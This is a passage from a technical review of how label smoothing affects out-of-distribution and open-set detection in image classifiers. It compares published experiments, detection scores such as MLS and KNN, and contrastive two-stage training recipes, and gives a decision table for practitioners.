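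Harun and colleagues also trained new classifiers on each layer's features to tell the unseen classes apart. Stronger collapse was associated with worse results on this task (a correlation of −0.60). The two findings are compatible because detecting a sixth and a seventh skin condition only requires the encoder to keep both away from the known clusters, even if they overlap, while classifying them also requires it to keep them apart from each other.

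Zhou and colleagues also froze the features of their ImageNet classifiers and trained a new head on them to classify CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 81.4% with features learned from hard labels and 74.6% with features learned from smoothed labels. Smoothing had clearly removed useful information, but the test measured how well the features separated the new classes from one another, so it doesn't establish that detection of unseen classes would suffer.

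Errors on known classes are more direct evidence for the second prediction, because a classifier also misclassifies every input from an unseen class. Guo and colleagues found that misclassified CIFAR-10 test images moved closer to the mean of the wrongly predicted class as training went on. After temperature scaling, their smoothed networks also had a larger calibration error than the hard-label ones on all three datasets (for example, 6.5% against 5.6% on CIFAR-100). They attribute the larger error to stronger collapse, which they say makes the network more confident about its mistakes.

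Tightening clusters by other means can also lower AUROC. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested CenterLoss, a training penalty on the distance between each feature vector and the centre of its class. For a CIFAR-10 network, it improved accuracy but lowered average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. This is only weak evidence about smoothing, because the drop is small and CenterLoss, unlike smoothing, does not push the class means towards even spacing. Ray's detector is also unusual in that its last stage trains on photographs of house numbers, which are one of the three kinds of unseen data in the test.

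### The label-smoothed embedding hypothesis

Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the first prediction with smoothing itself. They hypothesized that smoothing contracts a network's internal representations, and that it draws examples of the same class together faster than examples of different classes. If so, inputs from known classes should be relatively closer to the training data, and distance to that data should become a better detection score.

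Their score is a version of KNN that uses several layers. For each layer, they find the distance from the input to its nearest training example (k = 1) and divide it by the average nearest-neighbor distance for the training examples. They then average the results over the last three or four layers, including the logits. Unlike Sun and colleagues' version of KNN, theirs does not scale the vectors to length 1 first.

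Bahri and colleagues trained small networks on five datasets, with hard labels and with smoothed labels (ε = 0.1). They tested each network on several kinds of unfamiliar data, giving 31 pairings of training dataset and unfamiliar data, with five runs for each. The AUROC values below show the range of results.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Hard labels | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 72.2% | 85.5% |
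| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 60.5% | 69.2% |
| Clothing | Japanese characters | 96.2% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.3% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten characters | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Smoothing raised AUROC in 26 of the 31 pairings. Eleven pairings do not really test for new classes, because the unfamiliar images are mirrored or upside-down copies of the known ones, or digits from another collection. Smoothing raised AUROC in 17 of the other 20.

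Most of these gains concern far unseen classes, as when a classifier of house numbers has to reject photographs of animals and vehicles. The closest thing to a near test is CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where smoothing added 2.5 points but reached only 59.8%, below the 63.3% from MSP. The CIFAR-10 networks were also weak by current standards. Bahri and colleagues used LeNet5, a small design from the 1990s, and trained it for ten passes through the data, compared with the 800 that Guo and colleagues used to study collapse. Both CIFAR-10 networks did worse than guessing when the unseen images were house numbers.

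Bahri and colleagues plotted these distances for two pairings, clothing against Japanese characters and house numbers against faces, and the results matched the hypothesis. Smoothing shortened the distance to the nearest training example for both known and unfamiliar inputs, but more for the known ones. The effect on detection varied by layer. In the network trained on faces, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, smoothing raised the AUROC from 71.7% to 76.0% at the layer just before the logits, but lowered it from 60.6% to 58.3% at the earliest layer tested. A detector that uses early layers may therefore benefit less.

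The paper also includes a proof, but the proof assumes most of what is in dispute. It assumes that all known inputs lie in one convex region and that smoothing shrinks this region faster than it pulls outside points towards the boundary. The ratio of an unseen input's distance to a known input's distance then rises. The proof does not cover an unseen class that lies inside a known cluster or between two known clusters, because any convex region that contains both clusters also contains the points between them.

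In the four pairings for which Bahri and colleagues varied the amount of smoothing, ε, AUROC generally rose to a peak and then declined as ε increased. The position of the peak depended on the data and the network.

### Distance to class means on five datasets

Rabin and colleagues used larger networks and some harder unseen classes. They scored each input by the distance from its features to the nearest class mean. They trained residual networks, a standard design for image classifiers, for 500 passes through the data on five combinations of known and unseen classes. They compared training with none of the regularisers under study, with smoothing at ε = 0.1, and with weight decay alone. The table gives the average AUROC over three runs.

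| Known classes | Unseen classes | Neither | Smoothing only | Weight decay only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | Other 4 from CIFAR-10 | 68% | 73% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 65% | 80% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 55% | 74% | 73% |
| 100 from Tiny ImageNet | Other 100 | 53% | 68% | 69% |
| 35 aircraft families | Other 35 | 65% | 57% | 66% |

Smoothing raised AUROC on the first four combinations by 5 to 19 points. Better classification cannot explain this, because smoothing changed accuracy by about one point at most, and on Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class collection of small photographs) accuracy fell from 62.7% to 62.1%. On the aircraft, smoothing lowered AUROC by 8 points.

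These gains are hard to interpret mainly because the baseline had no weight decay, which most modern training recipes include, and scored only 53% on Tiny ImageNet, little better than guessing. Weight decay alone matched or beat smoothing on four of the five combinations and scored one point lower on the fifth. The comparison therefore shows that smoothing usually improves the distance score of a network with neither regulariser, but not how much it would add to a network that already has weight decay. If the effects of smoothing and weight decay overlap, as Guo and colleagues' model suggests, the gains would not simply add up.

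Smoothing does not have exactly the same effect as weight decay, though. Weight decay cut the sum of squared weights in the CIFAR-10 network by 96%, while smoothing cut it by only 25%. Rabin and colleagues also measured average cosine similarities between feature vectors, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

| Average cosine similarity | Neither | Smoothing only | Weight decay only |
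|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiny ImageNet** | | | |
| Between known class means | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Known inputs to own class mean | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Unseen inputs to class means | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| **Aircraft** | | | |
| Between known class means | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Known inputs to own class mean | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Unseen inputs to class means | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On Tiny ImageNet, smoothing spread the class means far apart, and unseen inputs moved away from the class means. The angle between known test images and their own class means increased slightly. Weight decay mostly tightened the clusters of known images. The two methods reached almost the same AUROC through different changes, so combining them could help.

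On the aircraft, smoothing hardly moved the class means apart and left the unseen inputs about where they were. But the known test images moved away from their own class means, with cosine similarity falling from 0.92 to 0.86. Neither of the two predictions included this shift. The cosines are only a rough guide to detection, because they average over all class means and ignore length, while the detection score uses the ordinary distance to the nearest mean.

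Rabin and colleagues attribute the generally weak aircraft results to the similarity of the classes and to cropping, which may have removed distinguishing parts of the planes. The size of the dataset could also matter. It has about 50 training images per known class, a tenth as many as Tiny ImageNet, and a network can learn to give those images similar features without learning to do the same for new images of the same aircraft. One aircraft dataset is not enough to separate these explanations, or to tell whether smoothing generally harms detection of unseen classes that resemble the known ones.

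The experiments with stacked regularisers come closest to the missing comparison, which would train networks with weight decay, with and without smoothing, over several runs. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Rabin and colleagues combined weight decay with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image onto another and mixes their labels, and got an AUROC of 89% and an accuracy of 96.7%. Adding smoothing changed these to 90% and 96.5%. They ran each combination only once, so the one-point gain could be noise, and CutMix already softens the labels.

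## Deciding whether to smooth the labels

Label smoothing usually adds little accuracy, and temperature scaling can improve calibration without retraining. For a classifier that must detect unseen classes, the decision therefore depends mainly on how smoothing affects detection. Smoothing improved detection in some published experiments and worsened it in others.

### A sweep of smoothing strengths

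In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Cheon (2020) trained a 40-layer residual network separately on SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a range of smoothing strengths. The unfamiliar images came from other datasets, including handwritten digits, clothing, scenes and Tiny ImageNet.

Smoothing lowered AUROC at every strength, and larger values of ε lowered it further. As ε grew, the expected calibration error fell to a minimum and then rose. At that minimum, accuracy was higher than with hard labels on all three training sets, but AUROC was lower. At larger values of ε, AUROC dropped steeply for the networks trained on house numbers and CIFAR-10. A developer who chose ε by accuracy and calibration would have ended up with a worse detector without knowing it.

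Lee and Cheon explain the result by comparing smoothing with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give uniform probabilities to a set of outlier images. Writing CE for cross-entropy, the two losses are

outlier exposure = CE(one-hot, known example) + λ · CE(uniform, outlier)

label smoothing = (1 − ε) · CE(one-hot, known example) + ε · CE(uniform, known example)

Here λ sets the weight of the outliers. In outlier exposure, the uniform target trains the network to treat an image as belonging to none of its classes. Label smoothing mixes the same target into the labels of known examples, so it can be read as training the network to treat them partly as outliers, and more so as ε grows.

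The algebra is correct, and the conclusion must hold at ε = 1, because every example then has the same uniform target and the loss no longer depends on the labels. For smaller ε, the analogy explains why the network becomes less confident on known inputs, but not why it gets worse at ranking them above unseen ones. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the best output for a known example still gives its class a probability of 0.91, far from the uniform 0.10. The network could keep the same ranking at lower confidence. The analogy therefore plausibly explains the measured decline, but it doesn't predict one for every network.

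Lee and Cheon also found that student networks trained on a teacher's soft labels detected unfamiliar images about as well as the teacher, so soft labels do not by themselves ruin detection.

The sweep is a limited guide because most of its unfamiliar images are far from the known classes, and many differ in style as well as content. The paper also doesn't name the detection score. The score was probably maximum softmax probability (MSP), because the paper follows the published code for outlier exposure, so the results may not hold for scores computed from the features.

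### A stronger recipe that included smoothing

Vaze and colleagues found the opposite while testing whether better classifiers make better detectors. They improved the training of a small network with nine convolutional layers in stages and measured detection with the maximum logit score (MLS). Each network learned 20 classes from Tiny ImageNet and had to reject images from the other 180. The table gives averages over five ways of choosing the 20 classes.

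| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data, random cropping | 64.3% | 69.6% | 50.7% |
| 200 passes, better learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| The same, with stronger augmentation | 79.8% | 76.6% | 67.3% |
| 600 passes, schedule restarted twice | 82.5% | 78.2% | 70.3% |
| The same, with learning-rate warm-up | 82.5% | 78.4% | 70.3% |
| The same, with label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% | 74.3% |

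The appendix describes the final improvement in accuracy as the result of warm-up and smoothing together, but its table lists their effects separately. Warm-up (raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training) added 0.2 points of AUROC and did not improve accuracy. Smoothing added 4.6 points of AUROC, about a third of the total rise from 69.6% to 83.0%.

Better classification can explain only part of that gain. AUROC is a weighted average of two values, one for known inputs that the network classifies correctly and one for those it misclassifies. Smoothing raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, which shifted 1.7% of the weight to the correctly classified inputs. If the two values had stayed the same, that shift could have raised AUROC by at most 1.7 points. At least 2.9 points must therefore have come from better ranking of the inputs in these groups against those from unseen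 classes.

Noise is also unlikely to explain the 4.6-point gain. The gain is an average over all five class selections, and in a related experiment on the same dataset, AUROC had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across those selections.

The appendix gives the chosen value of s as 0.9 for Tiny ImageNet and 0 for the paper's five other standard benchmarks, but doesn't define s. It is almost certainly ε, because if s were the share left on the hard label, s = 0 would mean training on uniform targets alone, which cannot produce a classifier. An ε of 0.9 is unusually high. With 20 classes, it gives the labelled class a target of 0.145 and each other class 0.045, so the optimal logit gap is only 1.17, compared with 5.20 at ε = 0.1.

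Vaze and colleagues chose these values by accuracy on held-out images of known classes. Smoothing therefore did not improve accuracy on the five benchmarks where they chose zero, but we can't tell from this how it would have affected detection. The paper's other large gains came without smoothing. On CIFAR-10, for example, AUROC rose from a previously reported 67.7% for MSP to 93.6% for MLS with longer training, stronger augmentation and the change of score.

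The researchers tuned smoothing again for the bird, car and aircraft benchmarks, which separate near from far unseen classes, but did not report results with and without smoothing, so their only evidence that smoothing itself helps comes from Tiny ImageNet.

### Two versions of one ImageNet classifier

The software library Torchvision distributes two sets of weights for the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50. The newer set, v2, uses the same architecture as v1 but a more elaborate training recipe. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong and colleagues tested both on near and far unseen classes. Accuracy on the known classes rose from 76.18% with v1 to 80.92% with v2, while the change in detection varied widely with the detection score used.

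| Score | Reads | AUROC, v1 | AUROC, v2 | FPR95, v1 | FPR95, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | logits | 83.02% | 72.84% | 53.02% | 84.75% |
| ASH | logits from altered features | 83.97% | 53.53% | 49.62% | 90.59% |
| NNGuide | logits and features | 86.68% | 65.77% | 44.81% | 72.07% |
| KNN | features | 80.64% | 79.91% | 52.50% | 55.09% |

Out of 1,000 images from known classes, v2 classifies about 47 more correctly before any rejection. With an MLS threshold that accepts 95% of known images, it accepts about 317 more out of 1,000 images from unseen classes, and each of these gets a wrong label. With the nearest-neighbour score (KNN), it accepts only about 26 more unseen images.

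The other two scores depend on the logits in more complicated ways. ASH removes the weaker feature values and rescales the rest before the head computes the logits. On v2 it performs little better than guessing. NNGuide multiplies an input's energy score by a factor that combines the energy scores of the nearest training examples with their similarity to the input. Although NNGuide uses nearest neighbours, it also uses the logits twice, and its AUROC falls by 21 points.

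The best choice of score therefore depends on the training recipe. MLS beats KNN by 2.4 points on v1 but trails it by 7.1 points on v2. Switching to KNN avoids most of the damage on v2, but v2 with KNN is still a worse detector than v1 with MLS or NNGuide. Xiong and colleagues found a similar decline from v1 to v2 in other architectures, including transformers.

This comparison cannot attribute the decline to smoothing, because the v2 recipe also adds:

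- mixup
- random erasing, which blanks out patches of images
- TrivialAugment, which applies random image transformations
- longer training
- different weight decay
- a running average of the network's weights

### One change at a time

To separate the effects of these ingredients, Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on ImageNet200, adding one ingredient at a time to the v1 recipe. With MLS, only label smoothing and mixup lowered AUROC substantially. Mixup reduced it from 87.00% to 84.00%, while accuracy rose from 86.37% to 86.87%. Random erasing, TrivialAugment, longer training, the new weight decay and weight averaging had little effect. When they combined all four changes to the images and labels, AUROC fell about as far as it did with the whole v2 recipe.

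With KNN, no single ingredient changed AUROC by more than about one point. This agrees with the torchvision comparison, but here the networks differ in only one respect. It is also consistent with the measurement that smoothing reduces the top logit proportionally more for known inputs than for unseen ones, since that reduction affects MLS directly but not KNN.

A second test of smoothing uses the training recipe that Xiong and colleagues designed to improve detection. The recipe keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, and modifies mixup so that blended images get lower top logits than ordinary ones. Adding label smoothing lowered both AUROC, from 87.88% to 87.17%, and accuracy, from 87.67% to 87.33%. The drop in AUROC is much smaller than with the v1 recipe, perhaps because the new recipe ends by retraining the head without smoothing. If so, the remaining 0.7-point drop comes from smoothing's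 effect on the encoder.

The ablation is better evidence of which ingredients lower AUROC than of how much they lower it. The full v2 recipe, shortened to 100 passes, lowered AUROC on ImageNet200 by 4.2 points, from 87.00% to 82.78%. On the full ImageNet, the difference between v1 and v2 was 10.2 points. The larger experiment used a deeper network, five times as many classes and longer training. Without a matching ablation for that experiment, we can't tell how much of the extra six points came from smoothing, from mixup or from an interaction with these other differences.

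### Accuracy as a guide

Vaze and colleagues found strong correlations between accuracy and AUROC, including one of almost 1 among ImageNet classifiers of the ResNet family. But ResNets differ in size, and changing a model's size may affect detection differently than changing its labels does. A developer therefore can't assume that smoothing helps detection whenever it improves accuracy.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detection scores on 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the ordinary classifier's 76.2%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08.

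Most of the classifiers below 76.2% were trained to resist small, deliberate changes to images, which reduces accuracy. The rising part of the curve is therefore weak evidence about an ordinary classifier that someone might train with smoothed labels. A correlation of −0.08 is also too weak to show that accuracy harms detection. Above 76.2%, a gain in accuracy gives almost no information about how well the average detector performs.

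Higher accuracy still helps some scores because they separate known inputs from unseen classes better when the network classifies the known inputs correctly. Across these classifiers, Krumpl and colleagues found that MSP had an average AUROC of 90.7% when the known inputs were classified correctly, but only 67.7% when they were misclassified. For KNN, the values were 89.1% and 84.0%. If a new recipe raised accuracy by five points and left these values unchanged, MSP would gain about 1.2 points of AUROC and KNN about 0.3. The falls in MLS, ASH and NNGuide between the torchvision versions are far larger than these gains.

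Krumpl and colleagues also found that the kind of unfamiliar data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of recipe and score accounted for 21%, far more than either did alone, so it is hard to judge whether a recipe is good or bad for detection without knowing the score. Mixup, CutMix and the torchvision v2 recipe narrowed the range of top logits and increased the overlap between known and unfamiliar images. Scores based on distances or feature statistics were steadier, and the researchers recommend them for classifiers with strong regularisation. The study supports the pattern in the torchvision comparison, but its recipes combine many changes, so it does not isolate the effect of smoothing.

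### Why the results disagree

The choice of detection score is the best-tested explanation for why results differ. Xiong and colleagues computed MLS and KNN scores from the same networks and found that smoothing worsened detection substantially with MLS but hardly at all with KNN. The score may also help explain why two studies of house-number classifiers disagree. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, smoothing lowered AUROC for Lee and Cheon but raised it for Bahri and colleagues, who used nearest-neighbour distances. This contrast is much weaker evidence than a comparison within one network, because the two studies' networks also differed greatly in size and training.

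The v2 recipe combines several changes, which explains how v2 can be a better classifier and a worse detector. Several of the changes can raise accuracy, and two lower AUROC under MLS. The ImageNet200 experiments tested this directly. The combination of changes does not explain the gain on Tiny ImageNet, because Vaze and colleagues also report the result of adding only smoothing.

That leaves a real conflict between two experiments that both used MLS and both isolated smoothing.

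| | Vaze and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of smoothing on AUROC | Rise of 4.6 points | Substantial fall |
| AUROC with hard labels | 78.4% | 87.0% |
| Known classes | 20 | 200 |
| Network | Nine convolutional layers | ResNet-18 |
| Passes through the data | 600 | 100 |
| ε | 0.9 (probable) | 0.1 |
| Unseen classes | Other classes from the same collection | Average over near and far datasets |

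Neither paper varies these differences one at a time, so the cause is unknown. Smoothing strength alone is unlikely to be the cause, since Lee and Cheon found that larger ε did more harm.

The baseline is a more likely explanation. Tiny ImageNet has about 500 training images per class, so the network in the first column was trained on some 10,000 images, 600 times each. It had more opportunity to memorise them than a network trained for 100 passes on ImageNet200, where most classes have about 1,300 images. A regulariser could then improve the features enough to outweigh its effect on the logits. The 1.7-point gain in accuracy fits this explanation, because smoothing usually adds much less on ImageNet.

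The lack of weight decay that complicates the results of Rabin and colleagues cannot explain this gain, because Vaze and colleagues used weight decay, along with dropout and strong augmentation. A small training set may make smoothing helpful for MLS, but this is still a conjecture. Testing it would require training the same network on different amounts of data, with and without smoothing.

The kind of unseen class may matter too, but the evidence is indirect. In the Tiny ImageNet experiment, known and unseen images come from one collection, so the network cannot use differences in style to tell them apart. Most of the unfamiliar images in the sweep by Lee and Cheon differ in style as well as class. Perhaps smoothing removes information about style, which would harm detection in the sweep but not on Tiny ImageNet. However, smoothing improved distance scores in several tests with images from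 other datasets, which is evidence against this explanation.

There is even less evidence about near classes. The averages from Xiong and colleagues combine near and far datasets. Krumpl and colleagues found that AUROC varied less across recipes and scores for near classes, partly because every score performed poorly on them. None of these results shows whether smoothing harms MLS more when the unseen classes are near.

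### A decision table

The choice depends first on the detection score, because a detector that uses only features avoids most of the measured harm. If the score uses logits, the choice also depends on whether the developer can retrain the head. On ResNet-50 v2, retraining the head without smoothing or mixup raised MLS performance from 72.84% to 83.08%, about the level of v1. The last consideration is how close the unseen classes are to the training classes, because the evidence about it is weakest.

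| Score | Can the head be retrained? | Expected unseen classes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, MLS or energy | No | Far | Use hard labels. |
| MSP, MLS or energy | No | Near | Start with hard labels. Try smoothing if the training set is small, and compare the two on held-out classes. |
| MSP, MLS or energy | Yes | Far | Smooth only if it clearly improves accuracy, then retrain the head without smoothing. |
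| MSP, MLS or energy | Yes | Near | Compare hard labels with smoothing plus a retrained head. Prefer hard labels if the results are close. |
| ASH or NNGuide | Yes or no | Near or far | Use hard labels. Retraining the head left both scores below their v1 levels. |
| KNN or distance to class means | Does not affect the score | Far | Either choice is reasonable. Set weight decay first, then check whether smoothing adds anything. |
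| KNN or distance to class means | Does not affect the score | Near | Compare both. Smoothing improved some results with similar classes but cost 8 points on aircraft. |

The table lists hard labels as the choice when results are close because smoothing usually improves accuracy only slightly, and Xia and colleagues found that it also harms selective classification. Smoothing would therefore make a diagnostic tool worse both at withholding doubtful diagnoses and at detecting unseen conditions. These two effects need separate measurements because, as Xiong and colleagues point out, a classifier can rank its own errors badly and still separate known classes from unseen ones. They also cite earlier work in which methods that improved one task made the other worse.

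For the skin tool, the unseen conditions would be near to the known ones and the score might well be MLS, so the default is hard labels. But the tool has only five classes and perhaps few photographs of each, which makes it more like the Tiny ImageNet experiment than the ImageNet ones. Its developers could train one network with hard labels and one with smoothed labels, leaving the same condition out of both, and measure how well each detects it. Repeating this for all five conditions would show whether any advantage depends on a single one.

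## Choosing how much to smooth, and at which stage of training

In ordinary training, the encoder and the head learn from the same smoothed labels, so any benefit to the features comes with damage to the logits. Recent work on open-set recognition trains the two parts one after the other, so that the encoder can learn from smoothed labels and the head from hard ones.

### Two stages of training

The recipe builds on supervised contrastive learning, which trains an encoder by comparing images with one another. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2023), in *Contrastive Open Set Recognition*, extended it to soft labels in a method called ConOSR. Bahavan and colleagues, in the preprint *SmoothOperator*, use a version with these steps:

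1. The encoder computes features for a batch of images. A small extra layer, the projection, turns each feature vector into a vector v of length 1, and a contrastive loss with smoothed labels trains the encoder and the projection together.
2. The developer discards the projection and freezes the encoder.
3. A linear head learns to classify the frozen features, using ordinary cross-entropy and hard labels.
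4. The detector computes its score from the features or the logits, as with any other classifier.

The third step takes little compute because Bahavan and colleagues run each training image through the frozen encoder once, store its 2,048 features and train the head for 20 passes over the stored features. Training the encoder takes 200 passes through the images.

Using hard labels in the third step should protect scores such as the maximum logit score (MLS). *Adaptive Label Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes a smoothed network's smaller top logits, and the greater overlap between known and unseen inputs, to the reduced target for the true class. A head trained on hard labels never receives that reduced target. MLS recovered on ResNet-50 v2 after its head was retrained, which is consistent with this explanation.

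There is little direct evidence, though, for training the head on hard labels. Xu and colleagues smoothed the labels in both stages. The later methods switched to hard labels for the head but changed other things too, and their ablations vary only the first stage, so they don't show how much the hard labels contribute.

### Alignment and uniformity

For one image i in the batch, called the anchor, the contrastive loss is

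loss_i = −Σ_j S_ij log P_ij

P_ij = exp(v_i·v_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(v_i·v_k/τ)

The sums run over all the other images in the batch. The temperature τ is a small constant that magnifies differences in similarity, and S_ij is image j's share of the target. With hard labels, the images of the anchor's own class (the positives) split the whole target equally, and all other images (the negatives) get nothing. Smoothing the anchor's label gives the negatives a share as well. The ratio of a positive's share to a negative's is

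S_positive / S_negative = 1 + C(1 − ε)/ε

With 100 classes and ε = 0.3, each positive counts 234 times as much as each negative.

Because the shares sum to 1 and every v has length 1, the loss splits exactly into two terms:

alignment = (1/2τ) Σ_j S_ij ‖v_i − v_j‖²

uniformity = log Σ_j exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖²/2τ)

Alignment pulls the anchor towards other images in proportion to their shares, which draws each class together. Uniformity pushes the anchor away from all images, whatever their class. The labels enter only through S, which appears only in the alignment term. Bahavan and colleagues prove that this holds for four losses used in open-set recognition, so smoothing changes only the alignment term. Xu and colleagues had already derived the same split for ConOSR.

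Smoothing weakens alignment because it transfers some of the pull from the positives to the negatives. This seems to contradict the older finding that smoothing tightens clusters under ordinary cross-entropy. Splitting the loss into a term that contains the labels and one that does not cannot alone resolve the conflict, because cross-entropy splits the same way, into −Σ_k q_k z_k and log Σ_k exp(z_k).

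Smoothing has opposite effects on clustering under cross-entropy and contrastive losses. Under cross-entropy with hard labels, larger logits keep reducing the loss even if the clusters stay broad. Smoothing sets a finite gap between logits, which favours tight, evenly spaced clusters. In a contrastive loss the vectors cannot grow, so training can reduce the hard-label loss only by moving images of the same class together and other images away. That loss already favours tight clusters, and smoothing weakens this effect.

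A short calculation gives the size of the effect. If the anchor is equally similar to all positives and equally similar to all negatives, the loss is lowest when the two similarities differ by

τ × ln(1 + C(1 − ε)/ε)

The optimal similarity gap is the optimal logit gap under cross-entropy multiplied by the temperature. With 100 classes, ε = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, it is 0.55. The largest gap that 100 evenly spaced classes allow is 1.01, from a similarity of 1 within a class and −1/99 between classes. With hard labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but with these smoothed labels it is lowest at 0.55.

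The loss depends only on the gap between within-class and between-class similarity, so weaker alignment does not necessarily loosen the clusters. A gap of 0.55 can come from similarities of 1 within classes and 0.45 between them, which give perfectly tight clusters that lie closer together, or from 0.60 and 0.05, which give looser clusters that lie further apart. The proposition about alignment describes a term of the loss, so the geometry of the trained encoder still has to be measured.

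The calculation also shows that ε and τ need to be chosen together. At τ = 0.2, the same smoothing would require a gap of 1.09, which evenly spaced classes cannot reach. Smoothing would still weaken the pull between images of a class but never reverse it.

Temperature also affects the clusters directly. Kundu, Patil and Jaja (2025), in *Boosting Open Set Recognition Performance through Modulated Representation Learning*, report that a high temperature makes the known clusters more compact but lets more unseen inputs overlap with them, while a low temperature spreads out both known and unseen inputs. They therefore started training at a low temperature and raised it gradually. On three of the four small benchmarks they tested, this usually improved AUROC over a constant temperature.

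### Results with smoothing in the first stage

Bahavan and colleagues trained contrastive encoders with either hard labels or fixed smoothing, using ε = 0.3 for birds and 0.2 for aircraft and cars. Their unseen classes come from the same collections as the known ones and are divided into far ("easy" in the paper) and near ("hard") splits. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of AUROC over three seeds, with maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the detection score.

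| Unseen classes | Hard labels | Fixed smoothing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, far | 74.85 ± 0.87 | 76.65 ± 0.45 | +1.80 |
| Birds, near | 66.51 ± 1.18 | 68.76 ± 0.29 | +2.25 |
| Aircraft, far | 77.14 ± 1.06 | 80.28 ± 0.60 | +3.14 |
| Aircraft, near | 75.53 ± 0.72 | 74.82 ± 1.34 | −0.71 |
| Cars, far | 86.37 ± 0.80 | 88.49 ± 0.13 | +2.12 |
| Cars, near | 78.75 ± 0.82 | 78.70 ± 1.07 | −0.05 |

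Smoothing improved detection of far unseen classes on all three datasets, by more than the variation between seeds. It improved detection of near unseen classes only on birds. Detection of near classes did not change on cars, and on aircraft it fell by less than the standard deviation of the smoothed runs, so that drop could be noise.

Contrastive training with smoothing also had little advantage over ordinary cross-entropy on near classes. A cross-entropy network in the same study reached 68.42% on near birds, 75.13% on near aircraft and 79.53% on near cars. These MSP results alone therefore don't justify choosing a two-stage recipe.

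An earlier method from the same group shows a similar difference between far and near classes. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), in *SpHOR*, compare each image with one learned vector per class instead of with other images, and add a penalty that keeps the class vectors at right angles. They varied smoothing and mixup in the first stage and always trained the head on hard labels. These are averages over birds, cars and aircraft, with MLS as the score:

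| First-stage labels | Accuracy | AUROC, far | AUROC, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 89.56% | 86.94% | 79.42% |
| Smoothed | 89.00% | 90.22% | 79.10% |
| Mixup | 91.66% | 91.32% | 80.85% |
| Mixup and smoothing | 92.60% | 93.00% | 83.20% |

Smoothing alone added 3.3 points on far classes and subtracted 0.3 on near ones. On top of mixup, it added 1.7 points on far classes and 2.4 on near ones. A developer who expects unseen classes to be near the known ones therefore has more reason to smooth the encoder's labels if training also uses mixup.

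These scores probably overstate how well the method would detect truly new classes. The average accuracy in the last row matches the paper's encoders that started from ImageNet weights (92.6%), not those trained from scratch (88.5%). ImageNet includes dozens of bird species, so the encoder may have already learned to recognise some of the "unseen" birds. The encoders in *SmoothOperator* started from photographs of places, which makes this less likely.

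#### Length and direction

The *SpHOR* experiments also suggest that smoothing helps by making the length of the feature vector better at separating known from unseen inputs. When Bahavan and colleagues used this length alone as the score, smoothing raised the AUROC from 71.3% to 79.1% on birds, from 84.2% to 86.9% on cars and from 71.1% to 82.9% on aircraft.

They also compared the directions of feature vectors by taking each unseen input's cosine similarity to the most similar known test image. The average similarity rose from 0.69 to 0.75 on birds and from 0.75 to 0.80 on aircraft, and barely moved on cars. The paper treats this as a loss of separation, but the rise may be partly harmless, because the measure doesn't compare known images with each other. If smoothing made all feature vectors point in more similar directions, the average would rise even if the ranking of known and unseen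 inputs stayed the same.

A head trained on hard labels can use feature length, because longer features give larger logits, whereas the nearest-neighbour score (KNN) ignores it. In the full *SpHOR* method, with both smoothing and mixup, KNN and the maximum logit score (MLS) nevertheless had similar AUROC. Across encoders trained with and without ImageNet weights, MLS was at most 2.5 points higher than KNN and at most 0.3 points lower. The preference for KNN on smoothed one-stage classifiers therefore doesn't apply to this recipe.

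#### ConOSR

The evidence from ConOSR is harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues introduced smoothing and mixup together. Contrastive training on hard labels reached an average AUROC of 79.6% on Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unseen classes, and using smoothing and mixup raised it to 80.9%. On four easier benchmarks, the gain was between 0.2 and 0.5 points. The one-stage classifier that Vaze and colleagues trained with heavy smoothing reached 83.0% on Tiny ImageNet.

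Xu and colleagues also froze their encoders and trained new heads to distinguish the unseen classes of Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy was 41.3% after contrastive training with hard labels and 45.4% with smoothing and mixup. The improvement is surprising because smoothing under ordinary cross-entropy made features less useful for new classes, but mixup could account for it.

### A separate ε for each example

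Fixed smoothing weakens alignment equally for a photograph that the network already places well and for one that it confuses with another class. *SmoothOperator* instead gives each example its own smoothing strength, which changes as training proceeds. Bahavan and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. A linear classifier, the observer, learns to predict the class from the encoder's current features. Its gradients do not reach the encoder, so it only monitors the features.
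2. For each training example, the method subtracts the observer's probability for the true class from its highest probability for any other class. The result is the margin u, which runs from −1 for a clear example to 1 for one that the observer confidently misclassifies.
3. The margin sets the smoothing strength: ε_i = 2ε × sigmoid(−|α|u), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) and α controls how strongly the margin matters.
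4. The contrastive loss uses the label smoothed with ε_i.

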